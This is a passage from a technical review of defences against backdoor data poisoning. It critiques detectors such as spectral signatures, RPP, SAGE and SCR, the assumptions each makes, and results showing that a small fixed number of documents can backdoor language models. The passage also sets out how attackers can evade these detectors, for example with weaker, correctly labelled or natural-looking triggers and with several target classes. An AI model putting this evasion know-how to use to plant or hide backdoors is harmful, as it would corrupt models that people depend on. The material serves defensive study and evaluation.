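Hashes cannot reveal poison that was in the data from the start, and a team with thousands of contributors cannot vouch for them all. Software, however, can examine every sample quickly. Han and colleagues' detector checks 50,000 images in four minutes, after a one-time preparation of half an hour.

Triggers are also hard to hide because a model can learn one from a few samples only if it is strong and consistent, and software is good at finding such patterns. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, found that when they weakened a trigger without adding more poisoned samples, its success rate dropped from above 95% to about 20%. An attacker can make up for a weak trigger by adding more poisoned samples, but this makes the poison easier to find.

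### Spectral signatures and activation clustering

Two detection methods from 2018 are still common points of comparison. Both rely on the idea that a backdoored network can give two inputs the same label for different reasons. For example, it classifies one sign as a speed limit because of the number on it and another because of the sticker that triggers the backdoor. This difference may show in the network's internal calculations.

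The spectral signatures method works through the data one class at a time:

1. Train a network on the suspect data, including any poison.
2. For each sample xᵢ in the class, record its representation R(xᵢ), a list of numbers that the network calculates shortly before it gives its answer.
3. Calculate the average representation R̄ and subtract it from each sample's.
4. Find the direction v along which these differences are most spread out. Mathematically, v is the top singular vector of the table of differences.
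5. Score each sample by how far it lies from the average in that direction.
6. Remove the samples with the highest scores and train again.

The score is

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

Suppose 100 samples have the label "speed limit". Ninety are genuine and lie at 0 along v, and ten have the sticker and lie at 10. The average is 1, so each genuine sample scores (0 − 1)² = 1 and each poisoned one scores (10 − 1)² = 81. Real samples would vary within each group, but a gap this large would remain clear even with a good deal of variation.

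If half of the class is poisoned, the average is 5 and every sample scores 25, so the method cannot separate them. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, tested SPECTRE, a later refinement of this approach, and gave it the target class and the number of poisoned samples. It detected at least 97% of the poisoned samples in three attacks with correct labels that affected 10% of the class. In a fourth, which affected 50%, it detected 38%. The attacks differed in other ways, so the share of the class poisoned may not fully explain the drop.

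Activation clustering uses the same kind of recording. As Han and colleagues describe it, the method divides each class into two groups of similar samples and flags the smaller group. In their tests, this reduced the success rate of one backdoor from 91% to 4% but left another at 89%, almost the same as with no defence.

Neither method can distinguish poison from an unusual group of genuine samples. Ten school-crossing patrol signs labelled "stop" would also score 81 if they lay at 10 along v.

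### Stability under noise

Lin and colleagues' detector, RPP, scores each sample separately instead of comparing it with the rest of its class. They designed it for data with large differences in class size, which weaken methods based on class statistics. RPP relies on triggers being robust to random noise. A little noise may change a model's prediction for a normal photograph, but the prediction should stay the same if the photograph contains a strong trigger.

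The team first trains a preliminary model on the suspect data. It then adds noise to each image J times and calculates

score = (1/J) × Σ (largest change in any class probability)

If three noisy copies of a normal sign change the probabilities by up to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, the sign's score is 0.4. A sign with the sticker might give 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03, for a score of 0.02. To set the threshold for a suspiciously low score, the team scores images it knows to be clean. With 100 clean images and the usual setting of α = 0.05, the threshold is the sixth-lowest score.

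RPP comes with a certificate, a mathematical claim about when it will work. The claim is that RPP will detect a poisoned image if its trigger δ is large enough:

‖δ‖ ≥ σ × (Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Here ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and σ is the strength of the noise. p is the probability that the model gives to the attacker's class when the trigger is present, and ζ is an upper limit on the poisoned image's score. q is an upper limit on the chance that the model chooses the attacker's class for a noisy image without the trigger. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. With σ = 1, p = 0.99, ζ = 0.04 and q = 0.80, the minimum ‖δ‖ is 1.645 − 0.842, or about 0.80. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, changing nine pixels by 0.27 each would reach this minimum.

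The claim assumes that noise always lowers the probability of the attacker's class. It covers attackers who can add data but cannot interfere with training or the clean images, and it leaves out attacks with several triggers or target classes.

The certificate also depends heavily on ζ, which Lin and colleagues estimate with the detector's own threshold because nobody knows in advance which images are poisoned. But RPP flags every image that scores at or below that threshold, so if ζ were a valid limit, RPP would catch a poisoned image whatever the size of its trigger. The proof also uses the trigger's size to derive a minimum for the score, whereas a detector that flags low scores needs a maximum. The certificate therefore seems to guarantee much less than its wording suggests.

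A second guarantee limits the false-alarm rate to α + 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of clean images. For α = 0.05 and n = 100, that is about 6%. In the experiments, RPP flagged between 1.2% and 31.2% of the clean samples. An unlucky choice of the 100 clean images would push the rate above 12% less than 2% of the time, so it cannot explain 31%. A more likely reason is that the preliminary model had been trained on the inspected images but not on the clean reference images. Models tend to make more confident predictions on images they were trained on, which would make the inspected images look suspiciously stable.

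RPP detected between 87% and 97% of the poisoned samples from ten attacks on CIFAR-10 when the largest class was twice the size of the smallest. When it was 100 times the size, RPP detected between 52% and 100%. Lin and colleagues also tested RPP against an attacker who knew how it worked and used weaker triggers in 10% of the samples. RPP detected 99.7% of these when the classes were of equal size, but only 46.5% when the largest was 200 times the size of the smallest.

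### Comparison with verified examples

SAGE, Han and colleagues' method, starts from a few samples that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned. In the main tests on CIFAR-10 there were 22 of these, two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a different collection measures how similar each remaining image is to the verified ones. The estimated probability that an image is poisoned is

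g = Σ exp(τsⱼ)gⱼ / Σ exp(τsⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the similarity to verified example j, gⱼ is 1 if that example is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ controls how much more weight the closest examples get. (This τ is unrelated to the spectral score.) With τ = 10, an image with a similarity of 0.9 to each of the two poisoned examples and 0.5 to each of the 20 clean ones gets a probability of about 0.85, so SAGE removes it. If its similarity to the poisoned examples is 0.7 instead, the probability is about 0.42 and SAGE keeps the image.

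SAGE did very well against attacks that use no trigger and aim to make the model misclassify one chosen image. It found at least 480 of 500 poisoned samples on average and removed no more than 2% of the training data. It was less successful against the four backdoors, whose success rates fell from 90% or more to between 13% and 46%.

Finding the two confirmed poisoned samples could take more work than using them. If 1% of the data is poisoned, a random selection of 200 images contains two poisoned images on average. But if experts miss 86% of the poisoned images, as the professional annotators did, they would need to inspect about 1,400 images to recognise two. An investigation might supply examples sooner, but only after an attack has happened.

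### What clean references cannot explain

Yang and colleagues' method, SCR, tries to subtract everything normal from each image's representation and examine what is left. Like spectral signatures, it trains a classifier on the suspect data and records the representations. It then approximates each representation as closely as possible with a weighted mixture of representations of trusted clean samples from the same class. For example, a foggy speed-limit sign might be closely matched by 70% of one clean foggy sign and 30% of another. The sticker should remain in the difference, called the residual, because no clean sample contains it.

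A sample may have a large residual without being poisoned, if the clean samples include nothing like it. SCR therefore looks for a shift that many samples in a class share. It compares the size of this shift across classes, picks out any class with an unusually large one, and flags the samples in that class that lie furthest in the direction of the shift.

SCR had the best results of the three new detectors. On each of three image collections, it found an average of more than 99.5% of the poisoned samples across the attacks and flagged an average of fewer than 2% of the clean ones. After Yang and colleagues removed the flagged samples and retrained the models, the average attack success rate was below 1%. When they ran SCR on the same collections without any poison, it removed nothing.

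However, the average false-alarm rate can hide a loss of clean data concentrated in one class. In one attack on CIFAR-10, 500 of the 5,000 images in the target class were poisoned. SCR caught all of them but also flagged 2.44% of the clean images, or about 1,200. Only the target class had passed the screening step, so all of these clean images came from that class and made up more than a quarter of its clean samples. If that class were "stop", someone would have to check that the remaining data still included patrol signs.

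The screening step also depends on the attacker choosing a single target class. SCR compares each class with the median class, so an attack on most of the classes might make a large shift look normal. Skipping the step would not solve this, because SCR flagged between 47% and 63% of the clean samples when Yang and colleagues ran it without screening.

### What each detector assumes

| Detector | Assumption about the attack | Trusted samples needed |
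|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Poisoned samples are a minority of their class and stand out strongly in one direction | None, but the team has to decide how many to remove |
| Activation clustering | Poisoned samples form a separate, smaller group within their class | None |
| RPP | The model's answer survives noise when the trigger is present; one trigger and one target class | A clean set, with 100 images in the main tests |
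| SAGE | Undiscovered poison resembles the confirmed poison | In the main tests, 20 clean samples and 2 poisoned ones |
| SCR | Poisoned samples share a shift, and one class is the target | By default, 30 clean samples per class |

Thirty samples per class is 300 for CIFAR-10 but 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and every sample has to be clean. Han and colleagues report that Zeng and colleagues found that five earlier detectors became unreliable when less than 1% of their trusted set was poisoned. One of them did worse than a random baseline with a single poisoned image among 100. The newer detectors therefore still depend on provenance, but for a much smaller set of data, small enough for a team to collect itself or check with great care.

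Detecting a backdoor requires some assumption about the attack. Without one, Khaddaj and colleagues argued in 2023, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data. For example, an attacker who wanted a model to call any animal in snow a wolf could have supplied the same 20 wolf-and-husky photographs with the same labels. The files would be identical, so no analysis of them could distinguish the attacker from the honest experimenter.

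For the wolves, it doesn't matter whether an attacker planted the snow, because it needs correcting in either case. The patrol signs are different because they are a rare natural feature that the model needs to learn. A defender can tell only from the data that a small group of samples has an unusual feature and the label "stop". To decide whether that feature should determine the label, somebody has to know what the sign means on a British road.

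### A review of 183 papers

Most published defences don't inspect the data before training. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025. Fewer than 5% of the defences either worked before training or combined stages, while nearly 60% examined or repaired a finished model. More than 73% were evaluated on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, though the reviewers write in their conclusion that 73% used only these two. About 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

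Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, with five attacks, four kinds of network and three image collections. Two of the defences they tested worked on the data before training. Metasift tries to pick out a clean subset, while a defence based on clustering looks for groups of samples that are incompatible with each other. The table shows the average results for these two defences on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

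| Share of data poisoned | Metasift: attack success | Metasift: normal accuracy | Clustering: attack success | Clustering: normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 12.6% | 0.6% | 69.2% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 12.6% | 55.9% | 69.2% |
| 1% | 22.7% | 12.3% | 65.7% | 68.5% |
| 5% | 47.5% | 12.2% | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| 20% | 68.3% | 9.1% | 95.1% | 63.9% |

On CIFAR-100, clustering kept the models accurate but left most of the backdoors working. Metasift stopped more of the attacks but left the models too inaccurate to use, even when the data contained no poison. On ImageNet-1K, however, Metasift kept attack success at or below 1% and normal accuracy at roughly 66% to 80%, and no other defence did nearly as well. Testing only on CIFAR-100 would therefore have ruled out the best method for ImageNet-1K.

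Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, and they accept that this probably made some defences look worse than they are. But a team that doesn't know whether its data are poisoned has no obvious way to choose better settings. The results also depended on chance, since for more than half of the defences, attack success varied widely across ten repeats of a single experiment.

These findings are a reason for caution about the three newer detectors. Each performed best or nearly best in its own developers' tests, but none of the three papers compares its method with the other two. Their main tests also used fairly small datasets, and none covered text.

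### When a fixed number of samples is enough

Papers on backdoors usually describe the amount of poison as a share of the data, which may be the wrong measure for language models. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant as models grew. Larger models normally train on more text, so the poisoned share needed for an attack shrinks. The result may not hold for models much larger than those the researchers tested, or for hidden behaviour that is harder to learn.

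Suppose 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor, whatever the size of the model. They would make up 0.0025% of a training set of 10 million documents and 0.000125% of a set of 200 million. A rule that allows up to 0.1% of the documents to be untrusted would admit 10,000 in the smaller set and 200,000 in the larger one, so it protects less as the data grow. A limit on the number of documents from any one untrusted source would make more sense, although an attacker can pose as several sources.

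Inspection also becomes harder. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 250 documents, reviewers would have to read about 2.4 million documents chosen at random from the 200 million. A detector that caught all 250 and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce two million false alarms, or 8,000 for each poisoned document. The team could delete every flagged document and lose only 1% of its text, but it would probably never find out whether there had been an attack.

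Tests of detectors rarely use such small shares. The lowest nonzero poisoning rate in Abad and colleagues' experiments was 0.5%. Yang and colleagues tested rates as low as 0.1%, or 50 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-100, and SCR caught all 50. Carlini and colleagues' attack on a web-scale image collection needed a far smaller share.

### Harmless-looking data

Some backdoors are triggered by ordinary things rather than an added pattern. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) studies triggers such as a green car or a car with racing stripes. Each photograph is genuine and unaltered, so a detector that looks for small patches or faint patterns has nothing to find.

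Yang and colleagues tested a related attack, which uses natural-looking attributes as triggers and leaves the labels correct. On CIFAR-10, three of the eight older detectors caught almost none of these samples, while SCR caught all of them. SCR seems to have succeeded because the samples shared a shift in the network's representations, even though they looked normal to a person.

Language models may be an even harder case. In subliminal learning, a model trained on text written by another model picks up one of that model's traits, although the text seems unrelated to the trait. A filter that searches each document for harmful content would then pass all of them. A record of each document's provenance, specifically which model wrote it, would be more useful.

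### Inspecting the trained model

Data detectors often work by inspecting a model trained on the data. Spectral signatures, activation clustering, RPP and SCR all train a network on the suspect data and then look for samples to which it responds unusually. SAGE, the exception, uses a network that is never trained on the suspect data.

A team can also examine the finished model, which is its only option if it downloads a model without the training data. One approach searches for a small change to the input that pushes almost any image into the same class, since such a change may be a trigger. Abad and colleagues tried three detectors of this general kind, each on ten poisoned models. The detectors recognised some backdoors with simple triggers but missed Narcissus, an attack that leaves the labels correct. Inspecting the model therefore doesn't avoid the difficulty with correctly labelled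 poison.

Berta and colleagues compare models instead. They imagine a consumer-protection authority that sends clean data to a company and asks it to train a model. The authority trains several models of its own in the same way, some clean and some with backdoors. It measures the median distance between the company's model and the clean ones, and uses its own models to decide how large a distance is suspicious. The method needs fewer than 30 reference models, and in the best settings it could often separate clean from poisoned models completely.

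This works when the authority trusts the data but not the company that trains on them. It would not help a team that trains honestly on poisoned data, because its reference models would learn the same backdoor. That team needs to train its reference models on data from a different source, but then some of the distance between models will come from ordinary differences between the sources.

Finding a backdoor in a model also doesn't show which samples caused it. The team can reject the model, but unless it finds those samples, the next model trained on the same data will probably have the backdoor too. Inspecting the data can identify the samples, which people can then examine and trace to whoever supplied them.

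### When to rely on a detector

Published results are weak evidence of how well a detector will work on a new data set, so a team should test the detector on its own data. The team can plant harmless triggers in a copy of the data, run the detector with settings fixed in advance, remove the samples it flags and retrain the model. The test should measure how often the triggers still work in the retrained model, because a detector that catches 90% of 1,000 poisoned samples leaves 100, which may be enough to create a backdoor.

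The amount of poison in these tests should depend on the model. The team can reduce the number of poisoned samples until the backdoor no longer works, then check that the detector succeeds just above that number. Testing with 5% of the data poisoned would be pointless if the model learns a backdoor from 0.01%. Some of the planted samples should have correct labels. Some tests should also use several triggers or target classes at once, because RPP and SCR both assume a single target.

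A detector should also be tested against an attacker who knows how it works. Only about 58% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed considered such an attacker. Han and colleagues did not test SAGE against one, and they say that varied poison might evade it. Even if a detector stops 29 of 30 planted attacks, a real attacker can keep using the one it misses.

The team also needs to run the detector on data they have good reason to think is clean, and check whether the detector would delete a whole group of rare but genuine samples, such as the patrol signs.

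An alarm can lead to strong evidence of a backdoor, because people can examine the flagged samples and may find, for example, the same sticker on 40 stop signs from one contributor. If there is no alarm, the data may be clean, or the attack may not fit the detector's assumptions. In an assurance case, the absence of alarms can support a claim that the data contain no backdoor of the kinds the team planted to test the detector, with at least as many poisoned samples as in those tests. For other kinds of attack, the case has to rely on evidence about who supplied the data and who could have changed them.
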